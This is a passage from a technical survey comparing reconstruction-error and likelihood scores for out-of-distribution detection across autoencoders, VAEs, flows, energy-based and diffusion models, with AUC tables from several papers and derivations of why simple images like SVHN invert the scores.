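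The Wasserstein normalized autoencoder uses the Wasserstein distance itself as the loss. The network's weights affect this loss only through the Langevin steps, so the gradient has to pass back through the whole chain. The density is still the Gibbs density of the reconstruction error, so the two scores still rank inputs identically, but training no longer maximizes the likelihood. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* reports stable training and AUCs at least as high as those of every other normalized autoencoder in the study. The AUCs varied by less than 0.02 between random initializations. The model performed equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it didn't need a bottleneck.

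To test for complexity bias, the physicists swapped the two classes, as Finke and colleagues had done, training on one type of semivisible jet and treating top-quark jets as anomalies. The new model detected these too, whereas an ordinary autoencoder detected the anomalies in only one of the two arrangements. The paper says that the method mitigates the bias, and a test on one pair of classes can't support a stronger claim.

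The physicists chose the sampler's step size, noise and temperature partly by maximizing the AUC on semivisible jets, so the signal influenced the design. They limited this influence by rejecting settings whose negative samples didn't match the training data, even if those settings gave higher AUCs. They also used persistent chains with 5% restarts, which had failed on MNIST. Ten steps may be enough to explore eight dimensions but not MNIST's 784.

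The number of dimensions is also the main obstacle to using this loss on images. The error in estimating a Wasserstein distance from n samples shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Halving the error takes about 256 times as many samples with eight numbers per jet, and is impractical with 3,072 pixel values. Even for jets, computing the distance took about 90% of the training time. For larger inputs, *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* proposes, but does not test, the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages one-dimensional distances over many random projections.

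## AUC results across model families under one protocol

The normalized autoencoder's AUCs come from a 2021 study by Yoon and colleagues, who also tested autoencoders, a VAE, a flow, an autoregressive model and an energy-based model on the same datasets, with the same rule for choosing settings. Later detectors beat most of these models, but the study is still useful because it scores one VAE by both reconstruction error and likelihood and includes autoencoders with the same architecture.

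### Models and settings

The comparison also includes a Wasserstein autoencoder, which penalises differences between the overall distribution of its codes and a fixed prior. A VQ-VAE, which replaces each code vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, appears only in the MNIST test. For each training set, all the autoencoders have the same layers.

Du and Mordatch (2019) trained the energy-based model, IGEBM, with persistent chains of 60 Langevin steps and 5% restarts from random noise (*Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*).

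Yoon and colleagues tuned each autoencoder's code length separately over eight values between 2 and 256, so autoencoders with the same layers can have different code lengths.

The first table gives the AUCs for the hold-out class test on MNIST. R stands for reconstruction error and L for negative log-likelihood (NLL) or energy.

| Model | Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
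| Normalized autoencoder | R = L | 0.989 | 0.919 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.978 | 0.938 | 0.975 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| VAE | R | 0.954 | 0.391 | 0.978 | 0.910 | 0.860 | 0.939 | 0.916 | 0.774 | 0.946 | 0.721 | 0.839 |
| VAE | L | 0.967 | 0.326 | 0.976 | 0.906 | 0.798 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.751 | 0.935 | 0.614 | 0.813 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | R | 0.817 | 0.145 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.751 | 0.942 | 0.853 | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.799 | 0.805 |
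| VQ-VAE | R | 0.937 | 0.272 | 0.915 | 0.807 | 0.673 | 0.807 | 0.892 | 0.643 | 0.816 | 0.596 | 0.736 |
| Denoising autoencoder | R | 0.769 | 0.124 | 0.872 | 0.935 | 0.884 | 0.793 | 0.865 | 0.533 | 0.910 | 0.625 | 0.731 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | R | 0.819 | 0.131 | 0.843 | 0.734 | 0.661 | 0.755 | 0.844 | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.537 | 0.677 |
| IGEBM | L | 0.926 | 0.401 | 0.642 | 0.644 | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.851 | 0.572 | 0.747 | 0.522 | 0.672 |
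| PixelCNN++ | L | 0.757 | 0.030 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.483 | 0.642 | 0.596 | 0.307 | 0.810 | 0.497 | 0.545 |
| Glow | L | 0.803 | 0.014 | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.364 | 0.561 | 0.583 | 0.326 | 0.721 | 0.426 | 0.505 |

Yoon and colleagues write that the normalized autoencoder has the highest AUC for every digit, but in their results the Wasserstein autoencoder is ahead by 0.001 on the digit 3, and the VAE is ahead on 8 with either score. Two more models did poorly. DAGMM, which fits a Gaussian mixture to an autoencoder's codes and errors, averaged 0.423, and a re-implementation of Ganomaly, an adversarially trained autoencoder, averaged 0.553.

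The next table gives the results for photographs. It leaves out noise, on which every listed model had an AUC of 1.0. IGEBM has no ImageNet32 results.

| Model | Score | CIFAR-10 → constant | CIFAR-10 → FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | ImageNet32 → constant | ImageNet32 → FashionMNIST | ImageNet32 → SVHN | ImageNet32 → CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized autoencoder | R = L | 0.963 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.949 |
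| VAE | R | 0.002 | 0.700 | 0.191 | 0.662 | 0.030 | 0.936 | 0.132 | 0.501 |
| VAE | L | 0.002 | 0.767 | 0.185 | 0.684 | 0.028 | 0.950 | 0.132 | 0.545 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | R | 0.000 | 0.649 | 0.168 | 0.652 | 0.069 | 0.991 | 0.081 | 0.364 |
| Denoising autoencoder | R | 0.001 | 0.671 | 0.175 | 0.669 | 0.069 | 0.991 | 0.102 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | R | 0.006 | 0.650 | 0.175 | 0.655 | 0.005 | 0.915 | 0.102 | 0.325 |
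| IGEBM | L | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.371 | 0.477 | – | – | – | – |
| PixelCNN++ | L | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.639 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.238 |
| Glow | L | 0.384 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.856 | 0.169 | 0.479 |

The last table is for models trained on all ten MNIST digits. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Model | Score | Constant | Half digits | Chimeras | Omniglot |
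|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized autoencoder | R = L | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | R | 0.934 | 0.523 | 0.761 | 0.885 |
| IGEBM | L | 1.00 | 0.986 | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| PixelCNN++ | L | 0.982 | 0.154 | 0.334 | 0.665 |
| Glow | L | 1.00 | 0.948 | 0.445 | 0.653 |

### One VAE, two scores

Only the VAE rows compare two different rankings from the same model. On MNIST, reconstruction error has the higher AUC for eight of the ten digits and averages 0.839, against 0.813 for likelihood. If the two scores were equally good and the ten tests were independent, one score or the other would have the higher AUC in at least eight tests about 11% of the time. The tests aren't fully independent, because any two training sets share eight digits.

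The difference is larger than 0.03 only for 9 (0.107), 1 (0.065) and 4 (0.062), three of the four digits that this VAE detects worst. The likelihood adds the KL term to the reconstruction term, so one explanation is that these digits have codes that look ordinary, or even simpler than those of the training digits. Yoon and colleagues don't report the KL term separately or specify the VAE's pixel distribution, which could also account for some of the difference.

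On photographs, likelihood has a higher AUC than reconstruction error wherever the two differ by more than 0.01. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, likelihood scores 0.767 on FashionMNIST, against 0.700 for reconstruction error, and 0.684 on faces, against 0.662. With ImageNet32, it leads by 0.014 on FashionMNIST and 0.044 on faces. Both scores fail on SVHN, with AUCs of 0.185 and 0.191 for CIFAR-10 and 0.132 each for ImageNet32.

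Over the 18 tests, excluding noise, the two scores' AUCs differ by 0.026 on average. Neither score is consistently better, and switching between them never moves an AUC across 0.5.

The choice of score can still matter, even with the same model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a single Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and scored images in two ways. The first score, the Gaussian's likelihood, had an AUC of 0.02 on SVHN. For the second, they used the Gaussian to predict each pixel value from the preceding ones and measured how strongly the prediction errors were correlated down the image. Errors on images like the training data should be uncorrelated, so strong correlations suggest an outlier. This score had an AUC of 0.95. Reconstruction error and likelihood give similar results in the VAE probably because reconstruction error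 is a large part of the likelihood.

### Differences between models

The table below shows how much the AUC changes when the score, the model or both change.

| Change | Held-out digits, average | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE: reconstruction error to likelihood | −0.026 | −0.006 | +0.067 |
| Reconstruction error: ordinary autoencoder to VAE | +0.162 | +0.016 | +0.050 |
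| Reconstruction error: ordinary to normalized autoencoder | +0.278 | +0.745 | +0.169 |
| Ordinary autoencoder's error to Glow's likelihood | −0.172 | +0.085 | −0.428 |
| Ordinary autoencoder's error to PixelCNN++'s likelihood | −0.132 | −0.101 | −0.637 |

Only the score changes in the first row. The next two rows keep the score and the layers the same, so the differences in AUC come from training and possibly code length. Training the autoencoder against negative samples raises the AUC on SVHN by 0.745, more than a hundred times the difference in AUC between the VAE's two scores.

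The last two rows differ in score, architecture and training, so the difference of 0.637 on FashionMNIST could come from any of them. Likelihood alone can't explain it, because the VAE's likelihood has an AUC of 0.767 on the same images and the normalized autoencoder's has 0.819.

Comparisons between families can therefore favour either score, depending on the models chosen. On the held-out digits, the VAE's likelihood beats the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error by 0.136 AUC, but the VAE's own reconstruction error beats its likelihood. Reconstruction error also looks better when the autoencoder is compared with PixelCNN++ instead of the VAE.

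Architecture can affect detection even when the score and the training method stay the same. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) added layers to an energy-based model that compress its internal features to a fifth of their size. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the area under the precision-recall curve for SVHN rose from 60.7% to 78.0%. Repeated runs of the uncompressed model varied by more than this 17.3-point gain, but compression also improved the average over natural image datasets for all three training methods they tried.

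### Which outliers are hard

Most models trained on photographs give constant grey images the lowest scores. The ordinary, denoising, Wasserstein and variational autoencoders have AUCs of at most 0.069, and PixelCNN++ has 0.000. This fits the bias towards simple images described in earlier sections. Models trained on MNIST detect constant grey images easily, all with AUCs of at least 0.934. Most pixels in a digit are close to black or white, so a uniformly mid-grey image is unlike any digit even though it has no detail.

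SVHN is nearly as hard as constant images for models trained on photographs, and only the normalized autoencoder exceeds an AUC of 0.371. But a high AUC on SVHN doesn't show that a model recognises what the images depict. The Gaussian that Wang and colleagues used can't represent objects, yet its AUC of 0.95 is higher than the normalized autoencoder's 0.920. They also tested CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 classes that don't share its subjects, which removes many differences in how the images were collected. On this test, the likelihood of PixelCNN++ had an AUC of 0.49, and the correlation score based on the Gaussian had only 0.60. Applying the correlation score to a VAE's residuals raised the AUC to 0.84.

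The model families differ most on FashionMNIST. Among models trained on CIFAR-10, every autoencoder has an AUC of at least 0.649, while Glow, IGEBM and PixelCNN++ are all below 0.223. PixelCNN++ probably has a low AUC because the black background is easy to predict. Autoencoders may do better because clothes have sharp, bright outlines that a decoder trained on photographs reproduces poorly. The VAE's likelihood performs more like the other autoencoders' reconstruction errors here than like the other models' likelihoods.

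Reconstruction error and likelihood tend to do poorly on the same held-out digits. Across the ten digits, the AUCs of the ordinary autoencoder and PixelCNN++ have a rank correlation of about 0.8. Both models do worst on 1, which is simple, and poorly on 4, 7 and 9, whose strokes occur in other digits. The models differ in score, architecture and training, so the shared pattern must come mainly from the digits themselves.

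IGEBM detects half digits and chimeras well, with AUCs of 0.986 and 0.948, but its AUC on the held-out 9 is only 0.522. It apparently detects malformed digits but not well-formed digits from an unseen class. PixelCNN++ has an AUC of 0.154 on half digits, probably because the blanked half takes almost no bits to encode.

The perfect results on noise are partly due to selection. Yoon and colleagues left DAGMM out of the photograph tests because they couldn't train it to reach an AUC of 1.0 on noise. Elflein and colleagues found less than perfect results on noise for models trained on CIFAR-10. The area under the precision-recall curve averaged 70.3% for energy-based models trained by score matching and reached 83.7% for Glow, although some of the noise was Gaussian, unlike the noise Yoon and colleagues used.

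### Repeated runs and tuning

The normalized autoencoder's MNIST results are the only ones with error bars. Yoon and colleagues trained the model ten times for each digit and report standard errors between 0.001 and 0.024. The largest is for the digit 7, whose mean AUC is 0.975. Over ten runs, that standard error means a standard deviation of about 0.076. Since no AUC can exceed 1, at least one of the runs for 7 must have had an AUC below 0.8.

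The size of the test set adds little uncertainty. With about 1,000 outliers and 9,000 other digits, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is roughly 0.01. Variation in training is a bigger problem, especially for energy-based models. Yoon and colleagues' 2023 paper on MPDR reports how the area under the precision-recall curve varied over the last ten passes of training. With 5 as the held-out digit, it was 0.205 ± 0.108 for IGEBM and 0.259 ± 0.006 for an ordinary autoencoder. Stopping IGEBM's training one pass earlier or later could change its result considerably.

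Elflein and colleagues found even more variation when they trained an energy-based model on CIFAR-10 with Langevin samples. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 60.7 ± 24.6 on SVHN and 58.8 ± 28.2 on constant images. They treat in-distribution images as the positive class. Several of their worst results equal 30.69, which is the value for a completely inverted ranking if the two groups are equally large, whereas a random ranking would score about 50. The spread is so wide that some runs probably detected SVHN well while others inverted the ranking. Training always diverged with chains of 20 Langevin steps, the length that Grathwohl and colleagues had used, so Elflein and colleagues used 100.

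Tuning can also change the ranking of the models. The ordinary autoencoder has an AUC of 0.537 on the held-out 9, but it reached 0.825 with an eight-number code in the earlier experiment on code length, so tuning on constant grey images seems to have selected a poor length for this digit. An AUC of 0.825 would have put it above the VAE (0.721) and the Wasserstein autoencoder (0.799), but still below the normalized autoencoder (0.934). Choosing the length on the test digit would be unfair, but the example shows that differences of 0.2 or 0.3 between autoencoders can depend on the tuning set.

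For the photographs, the tuning set was MNIST. FashionMNIST is the least independent of the test sets because, like MNIST, it consists of bright shapes on black backgrounds. Elflein and colleagues selected models using data even closer to the test data. For CIFAR-10, they used validation images from CelebA and CIFAR-100, then tested on other images from the same two datasets.

### The same model in different papers

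The next table compares likelihood or energy AUCs from several papers, all with CIFAR-10 as the training data.

| Model | Paper | SVHN | CelebA | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Yoon and colleagues | 0.074 | 0.639 | 0.000 |
| PixelCNN++ | Du and Mordatch | 0.32 | – | 0.0 |
| PixelCNN++ | Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | – | – |
| PixelCNN++ | Wang and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.88 | – |
| Glow | Yoon and colleagues | 0.260 | 0.419 | 0.384 |
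| Glow | Du and Mordatch | 0.24 | – | 0.0 |
| Glow | Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | – | – |
| VAE | Yoon and colleagues | 0.185 | 0.684 | 0.002 |
| VAE | Xiao and colleagues | 0.193 | 0.465 | 0.258 |
| VAE, 64-number code | Wang and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.64 | – |
| VAE, 512-number code | Wang and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.76 | – |
| IGEBM | Yoon and colleagues | 0.371 | 0.477 | 0.192 |
| IGEBM | Du and Mordatch | 0.63 | – | 0.30 |

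The inversion on SVHN is reproducible for PixelCNN++, Glow and VAEs, although the AUC varies by up to 0.25. Results on faces are less stable. The VAE's AUC ranges from 0.465 to 0.76, and it differed by 0.12 between two VAEs that Wang and colleagues trained, which differed only in code length.

Model size may explain why Glow scored 0.384 on constant images in one study and 0.0 in another. Yoon and colleagues used a small Glow with 12 steps at a single scale and 64 hidden channels. Elflein and colleagues used 32 steps at each of three scales and 512 channels, and their result of 30.87 on constant images is almost a complete inversion.

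For IGEBM, the disagreement changes the conclusion, because an AUC of 0.63 on SVHN is better than chance, while 0.371 is below chance and means the score is inverted. The cause is hard to establish because Yoon and colleagues give settings for Glow and PixelCNN++ but not for IGEBM. Training may have stopped at different points, which could matter because Du and Mordatch noticed that OOD detection correlated with training progress. Random variation could also explain the difference, since the spread that Elflein and colleagues found for a similar model is wide enough to cover both results.

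The higher figure, 0.63, has become standard because later papers copied it, so its repetition does not independently confirm it. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* repeats it, and *Joint Training of Variational Auto-Encoder and Latent Energy-Based Model* (2020) takes its scores for the energy-based model from Du and Mordatch. In 2023, Yoon and colleagues also reported the published 0.63 instead of their own 0.371.

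Some results were also copied incorrectly. The 2023 table gives PixelCNN++ an AUC of 0.71 on constant images, but Du and Mordatch report 0.0 for constant images and 0.71 for blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs. The 2023 table also gives IGEBM 0.39 on constant images, the figure quoted earlier, but Du and Mordatch report 0.30.

New runs can also fall short of published results. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.91 on SVHN, but Yoon and colleagues obtained 0.784 with the same method. The normalized autoencoder's AUC did not drop, with 0.920 reported in 2021 and 0.935 in 2023, although the same group produced both figures.

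Even if IGEBM's 0.63 is correct, it does not necessarily mean the model estimates densities more accurately than PixelCNN++. Wang and colleagues tested this by treating a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution. They trained both models on 80,000 of its samples and created outliers by setting half of each latent code to zero, which tends to raise the density under the VAE. An accurate model should therefore give these outliers higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. Both models did, but the energy-based model separated the two groups much less clearly than the VAE did. So an energy-based model may avoid some inverted scores by underestimating the density of simple outliers.

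## Denoising error versus likelihood in diffusion models

The 2021 comparison included no diffusion models. Like a VAE, a diffusion model provides both a reconstruction error and a likelihood from the same weights. The two are closely related, because a diffusion model's likelihood is a weighted sum of denoising errors.

### The denoising error

A diffusion model's network, D, learns by minimising squared error to recover a clean image x from a noisy copy x + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ is the noise level, which D also receives. (Many papers also shrink the image by a factor α, but dividing by α brings back this form.)

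A denoiser's best possible output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. With little noise, there are few such images and the output is close to the original. As noise increases, more images become possible and the output blurs, until in the limit it is the mean of the training data. Noise therefore limits the available information, much as the bottleneck does in an autoencoder.

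For a test image, the denoising error at noise level σ is

e_σ(x) = E_ε ‖x − D(x + σε, σ)‖²

A detector averages it over a few noise levels that its designer chooses.

### The likelihood as a sum of denoising errors

A diffusion model can be treated as a VAE with many layers, in which a fixed encoder only adds noise and the decoder removes it one level at a time. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) gives the resulting variational bound, which has three parts. The first measures reconstruction from the lowest noise level. The second compares the noisiest version of the image with pure noise and is close to zero. The third is a sum of KL terms, one for each step between neighbouring noise levels.

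Each of these KL terms compares two Gaussians over the slightly less noisy image. One uses the true clean image and the other uses the network's guess. If their variances are equal, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, and the means differ only because D's output has replaced x. Working this out, the step from σ_k down to σ_{k−1} adds

½ (1/σ_{k−1}² − 1/σ_k²) ‖x − D(x + σ_k ε, σ_k)‖²

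to the NLL bound. Going from 2 to 1 multiplies the squared error by 0.375, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies it by 37.5. Errors are also much smaller at low noise, so the low levels don't necessarily decide the ranking.

With infinitely many small steps, the sum becomes an integral:

NLL(x) ≈ ∫ e_σ(x) σ⁻³ dσ + constant

The same σ⁻³ weights appear in a formula that Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use for the KL divergence between two distributions.

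The earlier PCA example shows how much the weights matter. The data had variance 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. The table gives the part of the ideal denoiser's error that depends on the point.

| Score | Point (10, 0) | Point (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Error at σ = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Error at σ = 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Error at σ = 3 | 25.0 | 7.29 |
| Errors at all σ, weighted by σ⁻³ | 5.56 | 4.50 |

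The last row equals the NLL of each point. At low noise, the denoising error ranks (0, 3) as the greater outlier, as the PCA reconstruction error did. Above a noise level of about 1.56, its ranking matches that of the likelihood.

The likelihood can also come from a flow equation, which carries an image to pure noise along a fixed path instead of a random one:

dx/dσ = (x − D(x, σ)) / σ

The log-likelihood is the log-density of the endpoint plus the log of the total volume expansion along the path. This is the change-of-variables formula for a flow with infinitely many layers. With a trained network, the bound and the flow equation may not give exactly the same value.

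Denoising error and likelihood can differ in the weights, noise levels and distance measure. The variational bound fixes all three, but the designer of a denoising score can choose them.

### Twelve pairs of datasets

Javid and colleagues compare many detectors on twelve dataset pairs, and the table gives five of their scores. DDPM-OOD is a reconstruction method from 2023. "Plain error" is the squared denoising error, which is one half of DUO, Javid and colleagues' own detector. EigenScore and the other half of DUO come later in this section.

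| Training data → OOD data | NLL | DDPM-OOD | Plain error | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.922 | 0.996 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.928 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.753 | 0.992 | 0.558 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.148 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
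| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.599 | 0.642 | 0.827 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 → CelebA | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.697 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.481 | 0.870 | 0.122 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 0.660 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.636 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
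| Average | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.704 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DDPM-OOD beats the NLL on eleven of the twelve pairs. The exception is CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where both are close to chance. Each AUC comes from 500 in-distribution and 500 OOD images, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 near 0.5, so the difference of 0.018 on that pair could be sampling noise.

Plain error beats the NLL on nine pairs and loses on the three where SVHN is the OOD data. It averages 0.276 on those three pairs. On the others, it averages 0.847, compared with 0.778 for DDPM-OOD and 0.581 for the NLL.

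Two results suggest that a diffusion likelihood may be able to do better than 0.584. Likelihood usually works well when the training data are simple, and Kamkari and colleagues' flow, trained on SVHN, detected CIFAR-10 and faces almost perfectly, but the diffusion model's NLL had AUCs of only 0.635 and 0.636. The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues made Glow a good detector of SVHN, but here it lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.545 to 0.540.

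Javid and colleagues don't say how they computed the NLL. If they estimated the bound from only a few random noise draws, the estimates would be noisy, which would pull every AUC towards 0.5, whether the score was good or inverted. That would fit the pattern, but diffusion likelihoods may also behave differently from those of flows. The gap between 0.584 and 0.817 is therefore weak evidence about the two scores in general.

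### Why OOD images can be easier to denoise

Plain error fails on SVHN for a reason that would remain even with a perfect denoiser. Let p be the training distribution, q the OOD distribution, and D_p and D_q their ideal denoisers. D_q can't be part of the detector, since q is unknown, but it helps to explain the error. Javid and colleagues show that the average error of D_p on OOD images splits into two parts: the error that D_q would make on them, and the average squared distance between the outputs of D_q and D_p. Subtracting the average error of D_p on in-distribution images gives

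error gap = (error of D_q on q − error of D_p on p) + mismatch between D_p and D_q

The first part compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, each with a denoiser specialized for it, and is negative when OOD images are easier. The mismatch can't be negative, because it equals σ⁴ times the average squared difference between the gradients of the two noisy log-densities. This follows from the link between denoising and gradients in the section on energy-based models. Plain error is lower on average for OOD images when the first part is negative and larger in magnitude than the mismatch.

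Take one-dimensional Gaussians with mean zero, variance 4 for the training data and 0.25 for the OOD data, and noise of variance 1. The ideal denoiser for the training data multiplies a noisy value by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Its average error on training data is 0.80. The ideal denoiser for the OOD data multiplies by 0.2 and has an error of 0.20 on OOD data. The two outputs differ by 0.6 times the noisy value, whose variance on OOD data is 1.25, so the mismatch is 0.36 × 1.25 = 0.45. The detector's error on OOD data is therefore 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65, and

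0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15 = −0.60 + 0.45

The OOD data have the smaller error even though the detector uses the wrong denoiser for them.

Switching from denoising error to likelihood doesn't help, because both scores increase with x² and so rank all points identically. Up to a constant, the NLL under the training distribution is x²/8, which averages 0.50 on training data and 0.03 on OOD data. The denoising error of a point x, averaged over the noise, is 0.04x² + 0.64. Both scores have an AUC of 0.156. Changing the noise level wouldn't help either, since the error increases with x² at every level. Nalisnick and colleagues described the same situation for flows, where the OOD data lie within the range of the training data.

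Shoushtari and colleagues argue that the denoising error of the in-distribution model should be larger on average for OOD inputs. Their argument rests on an inequality that compares two denoisers on the same OOD images. The inequality holds in the example, where the in-distribution model's error is 0.65 and the other denoiser's is 0.20. But detection requires the in-distribution model's error to be larger on OOD images than on in-distribution images, and in the example it is smaller, at 0.65 compared with 0.80.

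To check whether this explains the real inversions, Javid and colleagues used a second denoiser for SVHN and estimated both parts of the gap, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the training data. SVHN was much easier to denoise. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, depending on the dataset pair and the noise level, so SVHN still had the smaller errors. Trained networks are not ideal denoisers, but the sum of the two estimated parts matched the observed gap to within 8.3%, and to within 1.3% at noise levels up to 0.34.

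### Two reconstruction scores for house numbers

Plain reconstruction error and DDPM-OOD are both reconstruction scores, but they measure very different things. On CelebA against SVHN, plain error has an AUC of 0.558 and DDPM-OOD has an AUC of 0.992.

Plain error uses a single denoising step at each of five low noise levels. Under the usual schedule, σ ranges from about 0.05 to 0.52, for pixel values that normally lie between −1 and 1. A house number is still clearly visible under that much noise. The network only has to restore fine detail, and a smooth image has little of it, so a model trained on faces can denoise a house number without having learned anything about digits.

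DDPM-OOD, which Shoushtari and colleagues describe as a perceptual quality score, uses 350 network evaluations per image. These let it start from much heavier noise and remove the noise gradually. Once the noise has destroyed the digits in an image, a model trained on faces has to generate the missing content, and the result will probably look something like a face. The perceptual distance between the input and the reconstruction should then be large, even where the squared pixel distance might not be.

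This explanation is an inference, because no experiment varies the noise levels, the number of steps and the distance separately. Heavy noise alone is unlikely to be the explanation. Javid and colleagues prove that, as the noise grows, the error gap of a single-step denoiser approaches the total variance of the OOD data, minus that of the training data, plus the squared distance between their means. In the Gaussian example, this limit is −3.75, so adding noise makes the inversion worse.

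The choice of distance interacts with the noise level. Jaziri and colleagues trained a diffusion model on butterflies and tracked two similarity measures during denoising. SSIM separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from ordinary ones. LPIPS, which compares features from a pretrained network, fell more sharply for CIFAR images than for blacked-out ones, and the contrasts grew at later steps. A score that uses only one distance or one noise level would miss some of these differences.

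DDPM-OOD doesn't remove the bias towards simple images either. Javid and colleagues report an AUC of 0.208 on SVHN for a model trained on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images. A model trained on such varied images can perhaps restore a house number even from heavy noise. DDPM-OOD is also often worse on the pairs where plain error works. On CIFAR-10 versus faces, for example, its AUC is 0.642, compared with 0.827 for plain error.

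### Measuring uncertainty instead of error

Denoising error and likelihood both fail on the Gaussian example, but only denoising error fails on another example from Javid and colleagues. The training data lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them. When the noise is large compared with the distance between the sheets, the denoiser can't determine which sheet a noisy point came from, so it averages the two and returns a point near the middle. This is almost correct for OOD data but wrong for training data.

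Suppose the sheets are at +1 and −1. A noisy point at height y is denoised to height tanh(y/σ²). The table gives the average squared error in this direction and the denoiser's uncertainty, which is the variance of the possible clean heights.

| Noise level | Error, training data | Error, OOD data | Uncertainty, training data | Uncertainty, OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
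| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Denoising error ranks the two groups correctly at low noise but in reverse order at high noise. Likelihood ranks them correctly because the training distribution has zero density between the sheets. As σ shrinks, the error on OOD data approaches 1 and its weight in the weighted sum, σ⁻³, grows without limit, so the NLL is infinite. The designer of a denoising score has to choose to include these low noise levels, which the likelihood includes automatically.

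Uncertainty is higher for the OOD data at both noise levels, since points halfway between the sheets are the hardest to assign to a sheet. Javid and colleagues prove that this holds at every intermediate noise level. EigenScore is based on the same quantity. The covariance of the possible clean images equals σ² times the derivative of the denoiser's output with respect to its input, so one can measure uncertainty by changing the noisy image slightly and seeing how much the output changes. Shoushtari and colleagues estimate the largest eigenvalues of this covariance, standardise their sum at each noise level using in-distribution data, and add the results across noise levels.

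Uncertainty doesn't always detect out-of-distribution inputs. In the Gaussian example, the uncertainty is 0.80 for every input, so its AUC is 0.5. EigenScore's AUC on CIFAR-100 against faces is 0.427, the lowest of the five scores in the table. EigenScore is also slow. It needs about 7,000 network evaluations, or 9.48 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 3.62 seconds for DDPM-OOD.

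DUO measures sensitivity inside the network instead of at its output. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the test image.
2. Nudge the noisy image in 32 random directions, forwards and backwards, and record how an intermediate layer responds.
3. Add up the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these responses.
4. Repeat at three noise levels and take a weighted average of the standardised results.

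With the five evaluations for plain error, this makes 197 evaluations and takes 0.28 seconds.

A feature's value and its sensitivity to its input can carry different information. Suppose the training data are uniform between 0 and 1 and the OOD data are uniform between 2 and 2.5. A feature equals x on the first interval and 2(x − 2) on the second. Its values are uniform between 0 and 1 for both groups, so they can't be used to detect OOD data. But its squared slope is 1 for all training data and 4 for all OOD data, which separates the two groups perfectly.

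Javid and colleagues measure an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel the useful response. In their trained networks, SVHN images raised the sensitivity of intermediate layers, while the sensitivity of the output hardly changed or fell. To choose the layer without OOD data, they rotate in-distribution images or flip them upside down, and take the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. The sensitivity score alone averages 0.856 over the twelve pairs. It reaches 0.988 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.148 for plain error, but it is clearly worse than plain error when SVHN is the training data.

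### When combining the scores helps

DUO standardises both scores on in-distribution data and takes a weighted average. Let Δ_R and Δ_J be the average amounts by which OOD inputs raise the reconstruction and sensitivity scores, in in-distribution standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores on in-distribution data. The best linear combination separates the group means by d standard deviations, where

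d² = Δ_J² + (Δ_R − ρΔ_J)² / (1 − ρ²)

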